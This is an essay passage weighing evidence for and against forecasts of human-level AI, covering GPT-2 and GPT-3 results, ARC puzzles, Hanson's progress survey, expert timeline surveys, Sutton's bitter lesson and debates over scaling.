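The first convincing signs of a more general method came from language models. To train one, engineers give a neural network a piece of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the network slightly, to make that word more probable in similar places. It repeats this billions of times. The probability of a whole text is the product of the individual steps:

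P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 given word 1) × P(word 3 given words 1 and 2) × …

In practice the network works with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) explained why this might teach a network more than grammar. A narrow system estimates P(output given input), such as the probability of a French sentence given an English one, but a general system has to estimate P(output given input and task), because the same English sentence might need a translation, a summary or a reply. People can describe the task in ordinary words, so a model can take the task and the input as one piece of text and predict what follows.

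Web pages contain many examples of people doing tasks. One page in the training data quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and thinks the French word is somewhat better. A model that predicts "parfum" as the next word has translated one word into French. On other pages, answers follow questions, and summaries follow the abbreviation "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Nobody has to label these examples, because the page already contains the correct next word.

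Radford and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-2, a model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. They trained it on about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, and did no further training for individual tasks. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article and let the model continue. To get a translation, they gave it a few English sentences with their French translations, then a new sentence.

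| Task | GPT-2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 | People: 89 |
| Summarising news articles | 21.4 | Three sentences picked at random from the article: 21.0 |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 | Best system trained without translated examples: 33.5 |
| Answering general-knowledge questions | 4.1% correct | Systems that could look up documents: 30–50% |

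The first three scores measure overlap with text that people wrote, on scales up to 100. Most of the results were poor, and Radford and colleagues called the model far from usable in practice. But on questions about a passage, it matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. The translation score was also surprising, because the researchers had tried to remove foreign-language pages and only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly one five-hundredth of what similar projects used. GPT-2's much better knowledge of English made up for some of this shortage.

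A year later OpenAI repeated the experiment with GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, again gave the model each task as plain text, with an instruction alone or with a few worked examples, and did not adjust the network. On questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55, while GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with several. GPT-3 could also add three-digit numbers and use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing one definition. It still did badly on some tests of reading and logical inference. Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones, which suggested they were better at picking up a task.

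Developers have since added sound, images, computer code and much more training. A single model can now translate, transcribe, program and answer questions, although nobody built it for any one of these tasks. The forecasters of 2005 lacked this kind of evidence. It is much stronger than three separate successes, because the same training produces skills that engineers once had to build one at a time.

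### Does the model learn new tasks or recognise old ones?

These results could mean that a model has learned something general that it can apply to tasks unlike any in its training, or that its training covered so much that nearly every task people try resembles something it has already seen. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that allowed for both possibilities.

The mistakes models make are some evidence for the second interpretation. When asked a "who" question about a passage, GPT-2 often just replied with a name from it. Mitchell calls this "shortcut learning", in which a system finds a pattern that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and fails when the pattern changes. She also points out that researchers name their tests after broad skills such as "reading comprehension", which makes a high score seem to show more ability than it does.

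The 2025 WMT translation results fit both interpretations. General models handled Egyptian Arabic adequately where some specialised systems failed, but that dialect is widely used online. Machine translation failed badly in Maasai, which has little text on the web.

A better test uses tasks the model can't have practised. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that weren't known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. The paper offers this as a useful definition, without claiming it is the only correct one.

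Its test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. In the formal description given by *ARC-GEN* (2025), each puzzle has a hidden rule T that turns a starting grid s into a finished grid T(s). The solver sees a few pairs of s and T(s) and has to work out T and apply it to a new grid. For instance, if every finished grid in the examples mirrors its starting grid, the solver should mirror the new one. Knowing a lot of facts helps little because each puzzle has its own rule.

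The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored about half a per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. The March result was therefore not proof that language models can't handle unfamiliar tasks.

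Sceptics can still reply that a high score might reflect a lot of practice, whereas the definition behind the test requires learning with little. Once a test is public, developers can train their systems on similar puzzles, and programs like *ARC-GEN* can produce as many examples of the older ones as they like. The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent also shows that the software around a model matters a great deal, and people designed that software. *Generative AI vs. AGI* describes a system as narrow if people have to reconfigure it for each new kind of task. This objection counts less against Astra if OpenAI's features help with unfamiliar tasks in general, rather than mainly with games like these.

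Defenders can answer that human-level AI doesn't require much originality. Most of the jobs on Nilsson's list consist of tasks that millions of people have done before, so a machine that recognises nearly all of these tasks may pass the employment test without being good at anything new. This reply is strong for work that leaves a written record, but weaker for work that depends on knowledge of one particular workplace, such as which customer always pays late or which machine jams in damp weather. A new employee learns these things in a few weeks, but text from the web doesn't contain them.

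Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two interpretations:

| Test | If the model learns new tasks | If it relies on familiar ones |
|---|---|---|
| A task unlike anything in its training | It needs about as many examples as a person does | It needs far more, or fails |
| A familiar task with unusual details | Its accuracy barely changes | Its accuracy falls sharply |
| A job that nobody prepared it for | It improves with instructions and feedback | Engineers have to adapt it |

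The first two tests require researchers to know what is in a model's training data, which companies rarely publish. Work is easier to observe, and Hanson told AI Impacts that he would like someone to track the automation of American jobs over time as a possible measure of AI progress. He also said that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view that intelligence is a collection of small tools. The Transformer is a good candidate for such an innovation, since it accounts for much of the efficiency gained in training language models.

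The most useful measure for the forecast would be how much engineering it takes to automate each new occupation. If the hundredth job needs as much special preparation as the first, general models are just a faster way to build narrow systems, and the rest of Nilsson's list could still take a very long time. If the preparation shrinks towards the training an employer gives a new recruit, success at the first hundred jobs would be good evidence that the others are close.

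## Did past progress point to decades or to centuries?

In 2012 nobody had a record of how much engineering each newly automated job had needed. Hanson tried a rougher measure, asking experienced researchers how far their own subfield had moved towards human level in the previous twenty years. Most of the answers implied that conventional AI would need centuries to reach that level.

### Hanson's survey

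Hanson was an AI researcher at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he returned to the field to present a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI. The most impressive demonstration he saw there was a program that wrote sentences describing short videos. Human judges rated 27 per cent of its sentences as true and 8 per cent as describing an important event.

In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post he updated until 2017, Hanson guessed that research on probability had covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance from its starting point in 1992 to human-level ability. He had noticed no acceleration. He thought progress had slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on reasoning with probabilities had been such a large advance. Several colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed with him, and he began asking researchers he met elsewhere the same question.

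If a field covers p per cent of the distance in 20 years and its speed never changes, the time still to go is:

years remaining = 20 × (100 − p) / p

If 20 years of research covered 5 to 10 per cent of the distance to human-level ability, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years at the same rate, for a total of 200 to 400. Hanson's own estimate was less precise. He expected at least a century more, and perhaps a great many centuries, at the current rate.

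The table lists the answers he published for particular subfields, with the remaining time worked out from the formula.

| Year | Researcher and subfield | Progress in 20 years | Years remaining | Recent change of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson, probability | 5–10% | 180–380 | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell, reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 10% | 180 | None |
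| 2013 | Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | under 1% | over 1,980 | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie, language processing | 20% | 80 | Not given |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | under 1% | over 1,980 | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese, early vision in humans | 5% | 380 | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi, constraint reasoning | 10% | 180 | Slower |
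| 2015 | David Kelley, analysis of large data sets | 5% | 380 | Faster for 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz, language | 10% | 180 | Faster for 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault, robotics | 5% | 380 | Faster for 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt, explanations people can follow | under 0.5% | over 3,980 | Not given |

Hanson called this an "outside view" calculation because it predicts from the past record instead of from the details of current research. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives a good reason to take it seriously. Researchers know their subject's history much better than its future, and a question about the past leaves less room for wishful thinking about their own projects. Hanson also told people to judge each field as its members had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, a field that had redefined itself around its successes would always seem to have come a long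 way.

### How far is 5 per cent of the way?

The sample was small and consisted of people Hanson happened to meet at conferences and private events. A larger problem is that nobody had defined the distance to human-level ability. The estimates for constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in making a timetable without clashes) show how much this matters. Faltings and Kautz both thought machines had reached human level at it twenty years earlier, while Rossi, an expert on nearly the same subject, thought the field had covered only 10 per cent of the distance and was slowing down. She may have been thinking of turning a real problem into a form that a program can solve, which people still had to do.

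Speech recognition does have a scale. On the Switchboard telephone calls, the error rate fell from 43 per cent in 1995 to 12.6 per cent in 2013, and IBM's best transcribers and systems later got about 5.5 per cent of the words wrong. Measured in percentage points, the error rate had fallen 81 per cent of the way to that level by 2013. If each halving of the error rate counts as an equal step, it had fallen 60 per cent of the way. Both figures are far above the typical answer in Hanson's survey. Transcribing polite telephone calls is a small part of what people do with language, and Cardie and Kautz may have had all the rest in mind, but a forecaster who hears only "10 per cent" can't tell whether they did.

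Averaging the subfields may also give too early a date. A machine that passes Nilsson's employment test must be able to do jobs that involve gripping things, so the slowest essential subfield determines when it can pass. If progress continued at a constant speed, Dollar's answer would put human-level robotic grasping nearly two thousand years away.

### Would the speed stay the same?

Hanson's conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of constant speed. The same answers about the past can support either decades or centuries, depending on whether progress accelerates. Suppose a field has covered 10 per cent of the distance in 20 years, with about 3.3 per cent in the first decade and 6.7 per cent in the second. If progress keeps doubling each decade, the field covers 13.3 per cent, then 26.7, then 53.3, and reaches human level in just under 30 more years instead of 180. On the same pattern,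 a field that has covered 5 per cent needs about 39 more years instead of 380.

Constant speed was a reasonable assumption in 2012, because the people Hanson had asked had noticed no acceleration. But from mid-2015 onwards, as deep learning spread, all three respondents who commented on the speed of their field said it had recently increased. Hanson recorded their answers but did not change his original calculation.

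A common objection to forecasts based on AI companies' growing revenue is that a trend is weak evidence about the future unless we also know what causes it. This objection, which appears in the 2026 online discussion *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, applies equally to Hanson's extrapolation from slow, steady progress. He had no theory of why AI would keep advancing by a few per cent every twenty years, and the researchers he asked could not have foreseen that one new method would speed up several of their fields at once.

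Progress may still be speeding up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that development there, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, saying it would help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the figure. The figure is also based on one company's test scores, which are a narrower measure than distance to human level.

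In 2016, AI Impacts asked a larger group of researchers similar questions about past progress. At first glance, their answers did not imply such long waits, but nobody had analysed the data carefully, so this is only weak evidence against Hanson.

### What happened to language

Cardie's answer is the easiest to check. She said in 2013 that language processing had come 20 per cent of the way to human level in 20 years. At that pace, it would have come 30 per cent of the way by 2023 and would reach human level in 2093. Kautz's 2016 answer implies a date of about 2196.

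By 2020 GPT-3 answered questions about a passage nearly as well as people do, and by 2023 GPT-4 was not far behind people on sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. By any measure of progress that a forecaster could have used, the constant-speed estimate for language was much too slow. One could still argue that these systems were only 30 per cent of the way to a person's command of language, because tests capture so little of it, but that measure would be little help in predicting when a machine will be able to do a translator's or a paralegal's work, which is what the forecasts were about.

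Hanson responds to this kind of evidence by saying that people were impressed before. In the interview AI Impacts published in 2019, he said the current boom did not look different from earlier ones from the outside. The record partly supports him, since the translation program of 1954 and the expert systems of the 1980s both persuaded sensible people that much more would soon follow. He also argued that research rarely advances in big jumps. If so, and if nobody knows how much work remains, we have little reason to think that human-level AI is only five years away. According to Bergal's (2019) summary of the conversation, he expected it to take a century or perhaps several.

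This was a stronger reply in 2012 than in 2019. Earlier demonstrations had mostly worked on selected inputs, like the 49 sentences of 1954. By 2019, GPT-2 was doing several tasks it had not been trained for, on text that nobody had prepared for it, though it did most of them badly. Hanson had once expected brain emulation to arrive long before conventional AI. He later guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first, in an undated contribution to The Blaze, an American news site, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news.

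### Were earlier forecasters always too optimistic?

Another way to use the past is to look at how well people predicted AI. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a collection that MIRI had commissioned. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were much like those of non-experts. If people in every decade say "about twenty years", their forecasts contain little information about AI. Twenty years is also convenient for forecasters, because it is soon enough to interest an audience but long enough that few people will remember the forecast by then.

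The mathematician I.J. Good fits this pattern. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 his date was 1978, and by 1970 it was 1994, plus or minus ten years. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 24 years ahead when he published it in 2005. But Moravec's prediction in 1998 was half a century ahead, and Legg kept the same date for more than a decade, so the pattern does not discredit them in the same way.

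The result also depends on whose forecasts were collected. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined a later version of the collection and found that 46 of its 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of those interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. If the collectors had moved among machine-learning researchers instead, they might have found quite different dates. Muehlhauser therefore advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the data.

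He also checked the famous failed predictions. Some were genuine failures, such as Marvin Minsky's conviction in 1967 that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. Others look less bad in context. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in flexible manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was careless, even getting Alan Turing's first name wrong.

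A 1972 survey gives a better idea of ordinary opinion. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later. About a quarter were badly wrong by 1992, and nearly 60 per cent were wrong by 2022, but most had not expected human-level AI within 20 years. The enthusiasm of the 1980s was mainly about profitable expert systems. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three extrapolated computing power.

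Some prominent people were over-optimistic in one early burst of forecasts, and for about twenty years afterwards few experts gave dates at all. This history is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of a decade or two, but it contains too few independent forecasts to show that any forecast of a few decades must be wrong. Dreyfus's criticism did better than such a rule. He based it on an examination of the AI methods of the 1960s rather than a count of failed predictions, and Muehlhauser judged it largely correct about those methods.

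### What did researchers expect?

A forecaster in 2005 had almost no expert opinion to consult. The 1972 survey was 33 years old. A 2005 survey of 26 technologists gave a median date of 2085 for machines equivalent to the human brain, but few of them worked on AI.

Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report surveys they ran in 2012 and 2013 among four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at conferences on general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association and some of the most cited AI researchers. They defined the goal as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to Nilsson's test. In every group, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of such a machine was between 2040 and 2050.

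These 170 people were not a random sample. The respondents from the general-intelligence conferences, like those at AGI-09, were probably mostly enthusiasts, and AI Impacts adds that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Only 29 per cent of the highly cited researchers and 10 per cent of the Greek association replied.

From 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts led a series of much larger surveys of authors at the main machine-learning conferences. Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the results can be compared. A 2019 survey by other researchers is harder to use because it changed the definitions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The AI Impacts surveys ask about human-level AI in two ways. In one version, unaided machines can do every task better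 and more cheaply than human workers. In the other, they can do the same for every occupation. Both versions are about what will be feasible, not what companies will adopt.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2106 or later |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
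| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The latest results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its names. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that optimists about the field may be overrepresented. Grace defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, writing that misunderstandings have led people to think the surveys are less robust than they are.

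### Why the wording matters

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet researchers surveyed in 2022 put it 104 years later. The gap was 69 years in the 2023 survey and 56 years in 2024. The organisers say they do not know why it is so large. Perhaps people who read "occupation" picture a surgeon or a teacher and all the things that could go wrong, while those who read "task" picture something small and well defined.

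Smaller changes to the question matter too. Researchers tend to give later dates when it names years and asks for the probability than when it names a probability and asks for the year. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two definitions and reporting a range instead of a single median. On that basis, researchers in 2023 gave a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and 80 per cent by 2103.

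Hanson had this weakness in mind when he told AI Impacts not to believe researchers who say that human-level AI is 50 years away. The survey results support his advice. But his own question about distance is at least as sensitive to interpretation, as the answers on constraint satisfaction showed, so he cannot consistently reject one kind of expert guess for being vague while relying on another.

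The median date for every task also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents to the second survey gave at least an even chance that AI would, by 2028, build a payment-processing website from scratch or write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's. One year of research cannot have done 13 years' worth of work, so the forecasts must have been far off either before the change or after it. The researchers seem to have revised their dates in response to systems they had already seen, which makes the surveys more useful as a record of opinion than as a forecast.

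Recent short-range forecasts have also tended to underestimate progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated it most, and AI experts had also been somewhat too slow. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge, and 18 months is a short test. Still, making these forecasts more cautious because those of the 1960s were too optimistic would have made most of them less accurate.

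### How to weigh the evidence in 2005 and 2012

In 2005 the argument deserved more weight than track records or surveys, because there were so few of either. It still wasn't strong, because it gave reasons to expect continued progress but no measure of how much was needed. A careful forecaster would therefore have spread her estimate over a century or more, with substantial probability on later dates.

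By 2012 she could combine two sources that disagreed. Suppose she starts with the Müller and Bostrom surveys, which gave an even chance of human-level AI by the 2040s, and lowers this to a 35 per cent chance by 2042 to allow for the respondents' enthusiasm. She takes Hanson's estimate to mean a 5 per cent chance by then. The weights below are illustrative.

| Weight on the surveys | Weight on Hanson's estimate | Chance of human-level AI by 2042 |
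|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 75% | 25% | 27.5% |

All of these fall well short of the argument's claim of "probably within a few decades", but none is small enough to ignore. A forecaster who trusted Hanson completely would have been far too confident on the basis of about a dozen conversations. She also had good reason to change her mind quickly, because by mid-2016 four of the researchers Hanson had asked had told him that progress in their fields was speeding up.

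## Were the systems that succeeded the kind the argument had in mind?

The acceleration that Hanson's later respondents described came as deep learning spread. By the 1980s AI textbooks had stopped discussing neural networks, so anyone who trusted conventional AI then was trusting other methods. Whether later progress vindicates the argument depends on what its supporters meant by "conventional AI."

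### What did people mean by "conventional"?

In the 1970s conventional AI mostly meant writing down what people know. *Between the Booms*, Thomas Haigh's history of the field in Communications of the ACM, quotes the linguist Yorick Wilks, who observed in 1977 that almost all AI language programs shared a "strong emphasis on the role of knowledge". Programs seemed to need knowledge to interpret sentences such as "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". The two look alike, but "flies" is a verb only in the first, and to tell them apart a program apparently has to know that fruit flies exist and time flies don't.

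Statistical methods developed partly outside AI. IBM's speech group did not think of its work as AI, and its director, Frederick Jelinek, joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. The group needed a huge amount of English text before the web existed, and got most of it from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had typed into computers while defending itself in an antitrust case. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written grammars in language research.

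Neural networks took longer to return. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron learned to recognise images by adjusting 512 weights between a 400-pixel camera and eight outputs. Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that a network with one layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns, and most computer scientists lost interest. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised backpropagation, a way of training networks with several layers. It works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each weight contributed, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Most of the revival happened outside the leading AI laboratories. As late as 2011, when the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee, few were interested.

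Hanson uses "the usual methods" to mean hand-coded algorithms, "including statistics", which is broader than hand-written knowledge. Neural networks only partly fit this definition, because people write their training program but not the numbers it produces. Hanson still seems to have counted them, since he described the impressive AI demonstrations of the 2010s as products of the usual methods. Hall's definition was in effect the standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Its first edition, in 1995, had one chapter on neural networks out of 27.

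The broadest definition of conventional AI research includes everything except copying a brain or re-running evolution. The forecast about ordinary engineering looks wrong by Nilsson's classification, which gives neuroscience too much credit by putting neural networks under imitating the brain. Engineers took the idea of many connected units from the brain, but they have mostly chosen the details by finding out what trains well on a computer.

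One early product did use neural networks, the method that later succeeded. From the mid-1980s Bell Labs trained them to read handwritten digits, at first on postcodes from the US Postal Service, and in 1996 NCR built the software into its cheque-reading machines. The software's creators included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. For a forecaster in 1998, this was better evidence than AltaVista's translation service, which ran on hand-written rules. But nobody could have known then that the same method would work for language.

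### Eliasmith's forecast

In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015), Chris Eliasmith, who models the brain at the University of Waterloo in Canada, predicted machines with human-level intelligence and physical ability in about fifty years. Much of his evidence resembled Moravec's. He cited robots, Google's self-driving car and rising investment, including Google's purchase of eight robotics and AI companies in two months. But he blamed classical AI for the field's broken promises and expected brain-like methods to succeed. He wanted to design new systems that work as brains do, rather than emulate a brain.

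His group had built Spaun, a model made of simulated neurons that performed eight tasks, such as counting and copying handwritten digits. Ordinary computers were too slow for larger versions. He expected neuromorphic chips to solve this problem, because they imitate neurons that communicate in brief pulses and use far less power than ordinary computers. When he wrote, IBM's and Qualcomm's neuromorphic chips existed only as simulations.

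Eliasmith assumed that the number of neurons a machine could simulate in real time would grow tenfold every five years. Neurogrid, a chip from Stanford, could already simulate a million, and the brain has about 100 billion. At that rate the gap closes in 25 years, around 2040. His forecast left another 25 years for the other problems he listed, including slow robot muscles, poor touch sensors and the difficulty of making all the parts work together. He thought the last of these was the weakest point in his forecast.

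| Eliasmith's bet | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Classical, rule-based AI had been the wrong approach | Right for translation, speech and vision |
| Rising funds would speed progress | Right, but most of the money bought ordinary AI chips |
| Neuromorphic chips would probably become the standard hardware | Not so far; Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, simulates 1.15 billion neurons, about 1 per cent of the brain's number |
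| Large brain-research projects would guide the design of algorithms | Little sign of it; the EU's Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain |
| Scaling up standard backpropagation would not be enough | Too pessimistic about how far it would go; still in dispute for human-level AI |

He had considered backpropagation, the method that went on to succeed. Some researchers thought that using it in a large enough network might be all that perception required, but he wrote that he was "not convinced". He also thought that critics of neural networks in the 1980s had been right to say that standard networks could not handle difficult grammar. Language models trained by backpropagation now write grammatical sentences in dozens of languages. But he was writing before the Transformer, and he wanted machines with capable bodies, which text alone can't provide.

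Moravec and Eliasmith looked at robots, driverless cars and growing budgets, and backed different methods. A forecaster could take such evidence as a sign that progress would continue, but could not use it to predict which line of research would produce that progress.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results), proposed a rule for telling which methods will last. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise, and by a large margin. He found the same sequence in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision:

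1. Researchers build their own knowledge of the task into a program.
2. The program improves at once, which is satisfying.
3. Progress levels off.
4. A simpler method based on search or learning overtakes it by using far more computing.

The reason is that computing power keeps getting cheaper. Suppose expert knowledge gives a program the same advantage as 30 times more computing power, but the program can't make use of faster machines. If the available computing power doubles every year, a general method that uses it catches up in about five years. A researcher with a three-year grant therefore has good reason to add expertise, even if the work will soon be obsolete.

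Image recognition followed this pattern in 2012. AlexNet, a neural network that Hinton built with two students, easily won the field's main competition, beating programs whose designers had refined specialised algorithms for years. Go is an even clearer example. DeepMind's first champion program learned partly from human games. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, learned by playing itself, and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

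Sutton's rule supports Moravec's view that scale mattered more than most AI researchers believed. But it doesn't help much with dates, because it doesn't specify how long general methods take to win. Chess and Go are also favourable cases, because they have clear winners and allow unlimited practice. Driving is harder. Waymo relies on detailed maps that people prepare, and it runs a driverless service. Tesla replaced most of its hand-written code with a learned network, but it still had people supervising its taxis in mid-2026. The comparison isn't clean, because the two companies also use different sensors, but it is some evidence that built-in knowledge can still help in the short run.

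### How much human design remains?

Brooks replied to Sutton within days in a post called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that AI systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved into their design. For instance, people design image-recognition networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture, so the network doesn't have to learn this.

Today's language models contain human design at several stages. Engineers chose the Transformer's structure, and they choose its training text. After the main training, developers use people's judgements of a model's answers to improve the model. In a report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes feedback from thousands of people and identifies its cost as a major bottleneck. The report also lists tools that language models use to check facts, including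 calculators and citation indexes. These tools are often conventional in the oldest sense, as with a calculator, which follows rules that somebody wrote.

The objection refutes the idea that computing power alone explains the success, but it is weaker against Sutton's actual claim. Expert systems needed new rules for every subject, whereas the same Transformer design works for translation, programming and speech. Its designers supplied a way of learning rather than facts such as the size of a playpen.

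The training text is a more serious difficulty for anyone who attributes the success of language models to the bitter lesson, because it consists of what people already know. Sutton himself told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2025 interview that language models use enormous amounts of both computing and human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, language models fit his rule only partly and may turn out to be another example of human expertise that helps for a while.

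### Are current methods enough?

AAAI surveyed 475 people for the same 2025 report. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76 per cent thought scaling was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. Of those surveyed, 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent a company's research department. About a fifth were students.

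The report's phrase "scaling up current AI approaches" covers more than language models. TechSpot took it to mean adding computing power and data to current models. IBM's *Beyond big models* went further, reporting that most respondents thought deep learning alone was not enough. A researcher who expects deep learning to succeed after one more invention like the Transformer would answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question but reject IBM's version of the result.

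Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76 per cent may not be a share of all 475. Slightly more than 55 per cent answered questions on reasoning, and 61.8 per cent of those thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit rules and logic. That is about 160 people, or a third of the whole sample, although The Decoder attributes the view to over 60 per cent of researchers.

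The choice of AAAI may also have led the survey to overrepresent people whose methods deep learning displaced. Communications of the ACM explains that symbolic methods long dominated AAAI and that neural-network specialists felt more comfortable elsewhere. Their own conference had grown much larger than AAAI's by the 2010s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that experts have no track record of predicting general AI, however well they know current systems.

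Some of the doubters have strong credentials. Francesca Rossi, who led AAAI's study, questions whether bigger models will be enough. Russell, another panel member, told New Scientist that the vast investment in scaling had seemed misplaced to him because nobody had made a comparable effort to understand how the models work.

*Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) accepts that scaling helps but argues that the gains from enlarging a single model are shrinking. It recommends agents, systems in which a model plans, uses tools and acts in several steps. For the opposing view, it quotes DeepMind researchers who wrote in 2022 that scaling data, computing power and model size could produce an agent that can do many tasks and quickly learn more.

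The claim about shrinking gains rests partly on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well models of different sizes predicted text. With the best choice of model size, the result was roughly:

prediction error = constant × computing^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. The gains shrink, but this was already true before GPT-3, and models have become much more capable anyway. The formula predicts the error in guessing the next word, not which new abilities a small improvement will bring.

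LeCun's objection is more fundamental. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported his view that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn how the world works by predicting what will happen, from video and other sensory data, and to use those predictions to plan. According to AAAI's chapter on robots, text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers take for granted, and passively watching video doesn't teach a machine how to act. But the chapter also finds no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots. Moravec and Hall relied on the same premise, and it is still weak evidence for the same reason it was then.

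Models such as GPT-6 Astra, released after AAAI's survey, did well on unfamiliar puzzles, which is some evidence against the majority view. It doesn't settle the question, because their developers also added new kinds of training and tools, so both sides can cite the result. The dispute matters less to the original argument than it may seem, because the alternatives are also conventional AI. LeCun's designs are neural networks that engineers train, agents are language models with other software around them, and hybrid systems combine logic with learning. If the doubters are right, conventional AI could still succeed, but it would need more discoveries, and the dates would be harder to predict.

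### Which forecast was right?

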